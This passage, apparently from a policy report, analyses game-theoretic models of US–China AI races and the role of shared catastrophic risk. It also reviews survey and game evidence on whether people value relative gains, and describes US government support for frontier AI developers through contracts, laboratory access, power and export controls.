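The critical value of c is therefore 0.2 × 60, or 12. If c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they could have had. If c is 20, it is a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable, because a country that expects its rival to keep the baseline pace gets 70 by doing the same and only 62 by accelerating.

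Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, and accelerating raises its expected prize by 12. Even if c were 1,000, the country would prefer the −930 it gets by accelerating to the −942 it gets otherwise.

A larger c still helps in practice because the countries need to trust each other less. If r is the probability that the rival will hold back, a country should hold back when r × c is greater than 12. If c is 20, it needs to be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back. That threshold falls to 10% when c is 120 and to 1% when c is 1,200. Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification for a related reason. In all their games, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too.

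Their model assumes that each country counts only its own payoff. Grieco's formula for relative gains can be added with one change. With a relative-gains weight of k, the winner values its prize at A + k(A − B), and the loser values its own at B − k(A − B). The difference is

(1 + 2k)(A − B).

The weight appears twice because winning puts a country ahead and also saves it from being behind. As in the earlier thresholds, k does not multiply the shared cost. The country now prefers to accelerate against a restrained rival when

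(0.5 − x)(1 + 2k)(A − B) > c.

Raising k from 0 to 0.5 doubles the critical c from 12 to 24, and raising it to 1 triples it to 36. A danger that lowers each country's payoff by 20 could therefore support restraint between two countries that care only about their own payoffs, but not between two that also put a weight of 0.5 on the gap between their payoffs. For Grieco's defensive state, which minds the gap only when it is behind, the multiplier is 1 + k, so a k of 0.5 raises the critical c to 18.

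Chips and electricity from the state can have a similar effect by making acceleration work better. If k is 0 and they reduce x from 0.3 to 0.2, the critical c rises from 12 to 18.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which both countries keep investing until one succeeds. Let p be the chance that neither succeeds in a given round. If both have committed to a fixed pace, restraint is stable when the benefit that a country gets in each round from keeping the baseline pace, minus what it would get from accelerating alone, is greater than

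((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With c at 5, the baseline pace has to bring only about 0.8 more per round if p is 0.9, but 7 more if p is 0.5. Restraint is therefore easier when the decisive breakthrough seems far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Countries could also agree to respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, but only if they can detect it.

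### When the shared loss cancels

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* denies that a larger catastrophe deters countries at the end of a race. Two players could each deploy a powerful AI. Deploying costs I, and with probability π the AI works safely and brings the first player a prize of V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

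- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers leading to following whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. A player prefers to deploy first if the prize is above 12.5, but expects a net benefit only if it is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both rush to deploy although both would be better off if nobody did.

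If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 but the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which the players deploy at an expected loss. (The paper's formal statement subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion follows from its formulas.) For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

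Nuclear deterrence differs in this framework because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so waiting is worth about 0. With the same numbers, it would attack only for a prize of more than 37.5, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

Tan presents the model as describing a race already under way, whereas the RAND model describes a choice made before the race starts. The two models agree once the rival has decided to accelerate, because c then cancels in both. Tan accepts that the danger would matter again if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time. A leader with a prize of 30 would then lose 6 if it went ahead and nothing if it waited, so it would wait.

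The cancellation also depends on both players' systems being equally safe. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects its deployment to prevent some of the danger. Tan calls this additional reason to deploy the "saviour premium". The premium grows with D, so a larger catastrophe makes such a country more eager to deploy. It is worth 10 when D is 100, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, and 100 when D is 1,000.

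The same formula gives the opposite result for a country that thinks its rival is more careful. If its own system has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it deploys first only if the prize exceeds 28.6 when D is 100, or 157 when D is 1,000.

Tan proposes liability payments and prize-sharing as remedies. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 25, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first.

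### A catastrophe worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows the catastrophe to be much worse than losing, but finds that it can deter. Two states either race, with the 15% risk mentioned earlier, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs C, which may be greater than 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Depending on C and on how far ahead one state is, the model produces four situations:

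- In *Preemption*, both states race.
- In *Trust*, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses while the trailing one races.

Under the paper's formulas, Preemption ends when C reaches about 1.6 and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9 for two equally capable states with little technological uncertainty. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

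The thresholds change when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states choose the same policy, it pauses once C, the severity of a catastrophe, is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The trailing state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting safety is its best chance of catching up.

Safe Harmony contradicts both Tan and the RAND model, in which a country always wants to race against a rival that is racing. The results differ because a state that pauses in this model can still win the race, and its AI is then completely safe. Against an equal rival that races, the pausing state wins about 18% of the time. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15% to 12.3%, and if C is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

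A real moratorium would probably stop a country from building the system. If a state that paused could never win, the risk would remain 15% as long as its rival raced, and the state would always do better by racing too. Safe Harmony would no longer be possible for equal rivals. The finding that both states might pause if they trusted each other is more convincing than the finding that one of them should pause regardless.

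### Does holding back make a disaster less likely?

A single inequality can explain most of the disagreement. Let G be what a country gains from advancing, leaving disaster aside. Let q₁ be the probability of disaster if it advances, q₀ the probability if it holds back, and L the loss from disaster. The country should advance when

G > (q₁ − q₀) × L.

If advancing makes a disaster more likely, a larger L gives the country less reason to advance. If advancing does not change the likelihood of a disaster, L does not affect its decision. If the country believes that its own advance makes a disaster less likely, a larger L gives it more reason to advance.

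| Model | Does holding back make a disaster less likely? | Effect of a larger shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if the team that takes more care still wins | Deters cutting safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, if both sides wait and learn | Can deter early deployment |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, through the winner's own precautions | Raises safety or leaves it unchanged |
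| Abraham and colleagues, rival holds back | Yes | Deters once c is above the critical value |
| Abraham and colleagues, rival accelerates | No | None |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both equally safe | No | None |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rival less safe | No, it makes one more likely | Encourages deployment |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes, even against a racing rival | Deters |

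Exact cancellation is a special case. Suppose G is 12, as in the RAND example. If L is 600, the country should hold back when advancing would add more than 2 percentage points to the risk. If L is 6,000, that threshold falls to 0.2 points. A relative-gains weight of 0.5 doubles G to 24, but this raises the threshold only to 0.4 points. So when the potential catastrophe is very large, a small difference in its probability can matter more than a large difference in the prize.

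Advancing probably adds some risk in most cases, because the rival may cut its own safety in response or, as in the earlier calculation, finish a second dangerous system anyway. These models mostly leave out the second system because the race ends when somebody wins. The exception to this added risk is a country that can replace a more dangerous system with a safer one. Each side can easily believe it is that country, and if both do, the prospect of a larger catastrophe will make both hurry.

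### Defeat or destruction

In most of these models, states would rather be beaten by other people than destroyed by AI. A defeated country, unlike an extinct one, may recover its independence. Stafford and colleagues assume that rival leaders would prefer domination by the other country to the annihilation of both, and Emery-Xu and colleagues also rank a rival's safe success above disaster. Even in Tan's formulas, the follower gets 0 if the leader's AI is safe and loses D if it is not.

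A state would consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster only if it put a very large weight on relative gains, which is implausible for a state that wants to survive. If a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the loser, and a disaster is worth −500 to both, then k, the weight on the gap between the two countries' payoffs, would have to be 9.

Even a country that prefers defeat to destruction will hold back only if it thinks that doing so makes destruction less likely. In Tan's example with a prize of 30, both players would much rather lose safely than be ruined, but each still deploys because it expects the other to. This preference matters more before either side has committed, when one side's restraint may keep the other from racing.

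The preference may also be weaker in a ruler who expects a defeat to end in overthrow or death.

The Manhattan Project, which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, provides weak evidence. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. US officials went ahead anyway, so they were willing to run what they thought was a tiny risk of destroying everyone. They can't have done so to avoid defeat by Germany, which had surrendered two months earlier.

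### Companies and unequal countries

All of these models except the one by Bova and colleagues can treat a country and its developers as a single actor. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries guide companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists the same simplification among its limitations, and notes that American politicians also compete in elections, which may lead them to make short-term decisions against the country's long-term interest.

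The result can reverse when the company and the country are treated separately. Suppose that c is 20 for the country and x is still 0.3. Being first instead of second is worth 60 to the country but only 30 to its leading company, which would bear 10 of the shared cost. If the rival holds back, accelerating raises the company's expected prize by 0.2 × 30, or 6, which is less than its cost of 10. The company therefore keeps the baseline pace, which the country would also prefer if k were 0.

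If the government offers the company a contract worth 30 for finishing first, the expected improvement rises to 12 and the company accelerates. The company would also accelerate without the contract if the government covered half its loss, because the expected improvement of 6 would exceed the remaining loss of 5. In both cases the government has paid for a race that harms its own country. A government with k at 0.5 might want that race anyway, since its critical c is 24, and the unbacked company would then be more cautious than the government.

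The RAND model and Tan's basic model also give the two countries identical payoffs. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may focus more on developing the most advanced models, and China on spreading their use through the economy. If so, China may lose less by finishing second. Suppose China would lose 20 and the United States 60, and c is 5. China's critical c is then 4, so it would hold back if the United States did. The critical value for the United States is 12, so it accelerates whatever China does, and China follows because the shared harm is already unavoidable.

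That last step assumes that danger is the only drawback of accelerating. If accelerating also costs each country 5 in money and equipment, the United States still accelerates, but China does better by not accelerating, because it would spend 5 to improve its expected prize by 4.

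## Experiments and surveys on whether people want to win or to gain

The race models take the relative-gains weight, k, as given, but researchers can test whether it is above zero. They describe a policy that always brings a person's own country the same benefit and change only what the other country gets. If k is above zero, support for the policy should fall when the other country does better. Political scientists have run this test mostly on trade, and the evidence on AI comes mainly from opinion polls and games.

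### Trade deals that also help the other country

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. Each person read about a trade policy and rated it on a four-point scale. In one version, the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, and in another, the reverse happened. In the third, both countries gained.

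People cared a great deal about their own country. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Even when 1,000 foreigners would gain jobs for each American who lost one, only 22% favoured the policy. But when the United States gained, average support hardly depended on what happened to the partner. The averages were 2.78 and 2.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so k was close to zero for the sample as a whole.

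That average combines two groups with opposite preferences. In a survey two months earlier, Mutz and Kim had measured "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality. People who scored below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people who scored above it preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who had said in the earlier survey that trade creates jobs abroad and destroys them at home also preferred the policy that hurt the partner.

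Mutz and Kim compare this attitude, in its extreme form, to an Eastern European folk tale. God offers a peasant, Vladimir, anything he wants, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If each lost eye counts as −1, Grieco's formula gives Vladimir a payoff of −1 − k(−2 + 1), or k − 1, so his choice makes sense only if his k is above 1. The experiment shows that some Americans have a k above zero, but it cannot show whether anyone's k is above 1, because the United States never had to give anything up to hurt its partner.

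Some of the apparent wish to win may also be a factual mistake. Participants thought the United States gained more when the partner lost jobs, although the policy's benefit to Americans was the same. A person who believes another country's loss must be America's gain can prefer that loss without caring about the gap between the two countries.

A later experiment separated two motives that may have cancelled out in Mutz and Kim's average. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, 1,733 Americans recruited online read about a change to import limits and rated it from 0 to 6. Some read that removing the limits would benefit the citizens of both countries. When the description added that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans, support fell by 0.71 points when that country was China and by 0.29 points when it was unnamed, though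 the smaller drop could be chance (p = 0.08).

Other participants read that imposing limits would benefit Americans and harm the foreigners, and some of them also read that the foreigners would lose significantly more than Americans gained. With this addition, support fell by 0.80 points when the other country was unnamed and by 0.57 when it was China. Support should have risen if participants simply wanted the largest possible lead. When China was the partner, the share of people who explained their answer by concern for others rose by 16 percentage points. Mentions of retaliation did not increase, so fear of a Chinese response probably does not explain the drop.

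These Americans disliked falling behind, but they also disliked getting ahead by hurting people. They resemble Grieco's defensive state, which cares about a gap only when its rival is ahead, except that they also had some sympathy for the rival. In the earlier example where the rival had no AI programme, such a person would accept a risk of disaster of 10% or slightly less. The experiment never offered a deal in which both countries gained and the United States gained more, so it cannot show how much people enjoy a lead that harms nobody.

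### How competition changes the value of foreigners

Attitudes also differ between countries. *How Much is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) compared Americans with 2,000 Canadians who took part in the same kind of experiment in 2016. The American data appear to be those Mutz and Kim used, so only the Canadian results are new evidence. Canadians gave more support to a policy that helped both countries than to one that helped Canada and hurt its partner. Only 27% of Canadians thought trade created jobs abroad at the expense of jobs at home, compared with 50% of Americans. Even the Canadians who thought so gave the most support to the policy that helped both countries.

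Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to competition, which Americans view more favourably than Canadians do in international surveys. The two countries also differ in many other ways, such as their size and how much they depend on trade, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. The differences between individuals are more persuasive. In both countries, support for a policy that helped their own country and hurt its partner was higher among people with a high social dominance orientation and lower among people who scored high on empathy. Empathy made no difference to support when both countries gained.

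For Canadians, a gain of about ten foreign jobs offset the loss of one Canadian job, according to Political Science Now's *In new APSR article, political scientists ask*. Grieco's formula gives that trade a value of −1 − k(10 + 1), which is zero when k is about −0.09. A negative k means a person wants the other country to do well too, though here a foreign job counts for only a tenth as much as a domestic one. With that k, the original risk threshold of 10% would fall to 9.3%.

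The ten-to-one ratio is less exact than it sounds, because people barely respond to the size of gains and losses. Mutz and Kim varied the number of jobs from 1 to 1,000, and support rose only slightly as the total gained increased. Mutz and Lee describe an experiment by Pratto and Glasford (2008) in which participants weighed the lives of their own side against those of enemy civilians. The number of deaths mattered little, even when it was very large. Someone who answers this way may also see little difference between an AI accident that kills thousands and one that kills everyone, although the two warrant very different risk thresholds.

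### Rising and declining powers

In Powell's account, concern about relative gains comes from a country's circumstances, so news about those circumstances should change that concern. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) tested this in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* by surveying 4,394 people in China and the United States between December 2020 and February 2021. They showed some respondents a forecast in which their country's economy was rising or declining relative to a trading partner's, and then asked about a trade agreement with that partner.

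Learning that their own country was declining relative to an unnamed partner reduced support for the agreement by 43% among Americans and 18% among Chinese, measured as proportional falls rather than percentage points. People who read about a decline also expected their country to lose from the international order, which helps explain their lower support.

Support fell more when the partner was the other great power. Americans who read that their country was declining relative to China reduced their support by 86%. That figure combines the effect of decline with the effect of naming China, because no American group read about China without also reading about decline. The Chinese result is easier to interpret because participants read that their country was rising relative to the United States, which might have reassured them, yet their support still fell by 28%.

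The rival's behaviour may matter as well as its strength. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2023) report three survey experiments run in China between 2019 and 2021 on reactions to American trade barriers. They argue that when one country restricts trade, people in the targeted country become less willing to trade freely with anyone. None of these experiments concerned AI, but if attitudes to AI work the same way, American restrictions on China could make Chinese people less willing to cooperate on other matters too.

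### Messages about an AI arms race

An early experiment on AI dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, and its results came out in 2019. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, the researchers told every American participant that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles:

- One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
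- One warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

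Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that a national-security framing does little, because all the participants, including those who read no article, had already heard that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore cannot show what people would have thought without any mention of a race. It also does not explain why the same warning of war had a clear effect when attributed to Musk but not to Hawking.

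Many participants saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment. A politician could therefore cite the same public as wanting to compete or to cooperate, depending on which question the pollster asked.

### How much Americans want to lead

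More recent polls seem to disagree about how much Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded from a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people that the public shares the government's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Participants rated the importance of US leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and 72% chose 6 or higher.

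A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% of 3,488 US adults called US leadership in AI extremely or very important. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but much of the difference comes from which answers each organisation counted. Another 34% of Pew's sample called leadership somewhat important, for a total of 77%. RAND's figure would have been 57% instead of 72% if it had counted only ratings of 8 or higher, and 45%, almost the same as Pew's, if it had counted only ratings of 9 or 10.

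Neither question mentions a trade-off, so a person can call leadership very important and still refuse to take any extra risk for it. Answers also vary considerably by group. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figures were 56% for people aged 65 and over and 26% for those under 30.

*What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,500 adults that YouGov conducted for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in late 2025. Three quarters said it was important to them that their country had global power and influence. Yet 62% said their own lives would not get worse if China gained more power than the United States, and only 14% expected their lives to become much worse.

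Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would not want to sacrifice much to stay ahead. This is plausible, but their poll did not ask what people would be willing to sacrifice. It also asked about people's own lives, and Mutz and Kim's results suggest that Americans judge trade largely by its effect on the country. Someone could expect no personal harm from China's rise and still want to prevent it.

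The answers suggest that most Americans do not consider second place nearly as bad as a disaster. The "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which is the ratio of the loss from defeat to the loss from disaster, would then be fairly low. But the question was about power in general, and people might answer differently if they imagined a Chinese government that alone controlled a superintelligence.

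Many Americans believe their country is already behind China. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. In the Carnegie poll, 63% said China had a technological advantage. If news of decline affects opinions on AI as it affected opinions on trade, these beliefs, accurate or not, could make people less willing to cooperate with China.

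### Choosing between safety and the lead

A question that forces a choice is more useful for estimating how much risk people would accept. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the US lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, though their support was weaker than Democrats'.

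The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, in a survey where most voters also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters value both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety when they cannot have both. This fits a k that is above zero but too small to outweigh the benefit people expect from the rules. However, "stricter rules" could mean privacy protection or measures against fraud, and losing the lead was only a possibility. Voters also did not say how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept.

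Sponsors can also influence how a poll compares two goals. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. More people supported limits on AI and protection of copyright than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The result may well be accurate, but the coalition had an interest in finding it, and the popularity of two goals does not show which one people would give up for the other.

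Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which makes such comparisons harder to bias. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap between government regulation and self-regulation by companies, or between international and national rules.

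Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. But they had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in five of the other countries preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. The proposals did not mention a race or a rival that would benefit from caution, so the experiment cannot show how much of the preference for safety would remain if they did.

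### Chinese opinion

China was the seventh country in that experiment, with 2,036 participants. They also chose safety slightly more often than innovation, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.072). They preferred national rules to international ones. A weaker preference for safety does not necessarily mean a stronger wish to beat the United States, because people may expect more benefit from AI.

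In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. Of these students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could threaten the human race. While 35% supported a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems, 43% opposed it. By comparison, about 60% of Americans supported a pause in YouGov's 2023 polls.

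Even so, 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Students who are optimistic about AI can therefore still consider its safety a shared problem. But they may have given the answer they thought was expected. Corvino and Li point out that support for cooperation and for regulation matches the Chinese government's position. Participants were anonymous but had to submit an account name from the messaging service WeChat to be paid, which could have made some of them careful about their answers.

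In Chinese surveys too, the wording of a question can make the public seem to want either to press ahead with AI or to control it strictly. Corvino and Li describe a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing in which 27% of participants supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported a pause in all research on large models. But 91% agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics and safety framework.

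### Games about AI races

Poll respondents lose nothing by giving a reckless answer, but players in an experiment can lose their earnings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid 338 people to play a race game with the same choice between safe moves and faster unsafe ones as in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and the winner received a prize of 100. Winners who had made unsafe moves could lose everything they had earned. Depending on the version of the game, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had played unsafe in every round.

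Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks would play unsafe more often. Neither prediction came true. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of their models, when the two players were level and the participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe.

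The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the same model, after both players had moved safely, each step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of a participant playing unsafe. This result was only just significant, and not significant in a version that left out the participant's first move. When the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead instead went with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han say none of these patterns should be read as cause and effect.

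Self-interest could also explain why players copied an unsafe rival. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival plays unsafe throughout a game of nine rounds, the average length. Under the game's rules, a player who does the same ties and expects to earn 6.8, while one who always plays safe loses the race and earns 5.4. If both always play safe, each earns 59. A player who cared only about money would therefore match an unsafe rival, just as each country in the RAND model accelerates once it expects the other to. The game shows how real people behave under these incentives, but it can't separate concern for the gap from self-interest.

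Simulation games with several teams are less controlled but closer to international politics. In the game Intelligence Rising, people play the US and Chinese governments and several large technology companies, all trying to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three people who had run 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024.

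The companies usually sided with their own governments. They often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Races tended to split the players into two national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. This outcome is worse than most race models allow, because they assume the loser accepts its smaller payoff. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, but they often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement.

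Running the games also made the facilitators more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to think that such agreements, which let each side keep its own system of government, were often necessary for the best outcomes. In terms of the race models, such an agreement would make finishing second less bad and so reduce the incentive to cut safety.

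However, these are three people's recollections, and the game's designers built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Different rules might produce more cooperation or less war. The players were also acting, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the designers of an earlier version of the game wanted to know how far states would "pick up the tab" for harm caused by their leading companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred across the 43 games, but none concerns who paid for the damage.

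### From trade policy to a catastrophic risk

The trade experiments give some evidence that people care about relative gains. They also suggest that k varies from person to person, and that the concern is stronger when the other country is China or one's own country is falling behind. But none of them includes a chance that both countries lose everything, which is what a risk threshold measures. A voter who rejects a trade deal because China would gain more might still refuse even a 1% risk of a disaster that killed people in both countries.

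Experiments about trade could understate or overstate how much people care about relative gains in AI. A lead in AI may have more military value than a lead in trade, so if Powell is right, people should care more about the gap in AI than these experiments suggest. But an AI disaster might threaten people's survival, which a bad trade deal does not. Waltz expected states to put survival first, and if he is right, the gap should matter less to them as the possible disaster grows.

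Leaders are also not a random sample of the public. Some people in Mutz and Kim's sample wanted the partner to gain and others wanted it to lose, so a country's choice of leader could matter more than its average opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. That group is much larger than the few people who would decide whether to launch a dangerous AI system, but its weaker preference for safety is a reason not to assume that leaders are as cautious as voters.

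Researchers have occasionally studied people closer to government. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, gave invented scenarios about a rising power to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to members of the public. They varied the rising power's foreign aid and investment to see how this affected judgements of its intentions. Think tank staff may advise a president or later join a government, but in this study they judged a rival rather than deciding whether to risk their own country's safety.

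Public opinion may matter more as a limit on leaders than as a guide to what they want. If most voters would give up the lead in AI for stricter rules, a president has less to gain politically from racing. But a Republican president depends more on Republican voters, who value leading in AI more than Democrats do. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the government has still been wary of public feeling about trade with the United States.

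A better experiment would ask directly about a shared catastrophe. All participants would read about an AI project that harms both their own country and a rival equally if it fails. If it succeeds, it benefits their own country by an amount that is the same for every participant. Half would read that success also helps the rival, and half that it sets the rival back. They would then state the highest chance of failure they would accept. If k is zero, the two groups should give the same answer on average. With the numbers used earlier and a k of 1, the first group would accept a chance of up to 16.7% and the second up to 25%. Former security officials would be the most useful participants, although they too would risk nothing by answering.

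## State support for developers in the United States

The US government buys AI from frontier developers, opens its laboratories to them, helps them find electricity and restricts the chips that their Chinese competitors can buy. It pays them much less than other customers and investors do. It can also punish a developer that refuses its terms, and in 2026 it threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the value of the company's defence contract.

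### Defence contracts

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The office wanted the military to adopt advanced AI faster (CDAO, 2025). The four contracts could total $800 million if the Pentagon exercises all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025).

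Anthropic's award ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors and had annual run-rate revenue of more than $5 billion. The contract could therefore add about 2% to its revenue. In the earlier example of a company that would gain 10 from success and could lose 20, increasing the prize by 2% raises the risk threshold only from 33.3% to 33.8%.

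Government business as a whole is worth more than this one contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a later lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes how the business grew. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government. Defence contractors were also building Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon.

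In return, the Pentagon wants few limits on how it uses the models. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

The contracts did not reward whichever company launched first, because four competitors received the same ceiling. They slightly raise the gain from advancing, since a developer has to keep its models good enough to win the next contract, but the sums are too small to change a decision about a dangerous system.

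### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, run by the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. On December 18, 2025, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the first partners. The department announced no payments to them. It required anything produced for the programme to be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably keeps the laboratories from depending on one company's systems.

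The companies get access to scientists, data and equipment that they could not easily buy. Anthropic described combining frontier AI with the government's supercomputers and decades of experimental data, and expected its partnership to last several years. According to FedScoop, OpenAI sent its vice-president of science to meet department officials because it wanted to work more closely with the laboratories. This access may help a company build better models, so it probably slightly raises the gain from advancing. The programme is open to many companies and does not favour the first to launch.

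The government can also withdraw this access. In early March 2026, after President Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's products, a Department of Energy agency sent the company stop-work orders. By June, the department listed OpenAI, Google and xAI as partners but not Anthropic. It gave no reason, but the dispute is the most likely explanation.

### Power, land and chips

A company that has raised billions of dollars may still struggle to find enough electricity for a data centre. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and new power plants. The same week, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres. The Ohio project described earlier also depends on electricity that the government controls.

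This kind of help can raise the gain from advancing more than a defence contract does, because it lets a company build a system it otherwise could not. It can also make a country willing to accelerate despite a larger danger, as in the RAND example. Officials can also withhold scarce electricity, so any company that wanted the Ohio supply had a reason to stay on good terms with the officials allocating it.

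Export controls protect American developers without funding them. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which slows Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers.

A protected lead can reduce what a country gives up by being careful. In the RAND example, a country that accelerated alone raised its chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, which added 12 to its expected prize. If export controls raised the American chances to 80% without accelerating and 90% with it, accelerating would add only 6, so a danger half as large would be enough to make the United States hold back.

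Chip controls thus reduce the disadvantage of holding back, at least in competition with China. They don't reduce competition between American companies, since OpenAI can still lose customers to Anthropic if it delays a launch. They could also backfire if they leave China close behind and more hostile. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, those are the conditions under which a trailing state gambles on unsafe technology.

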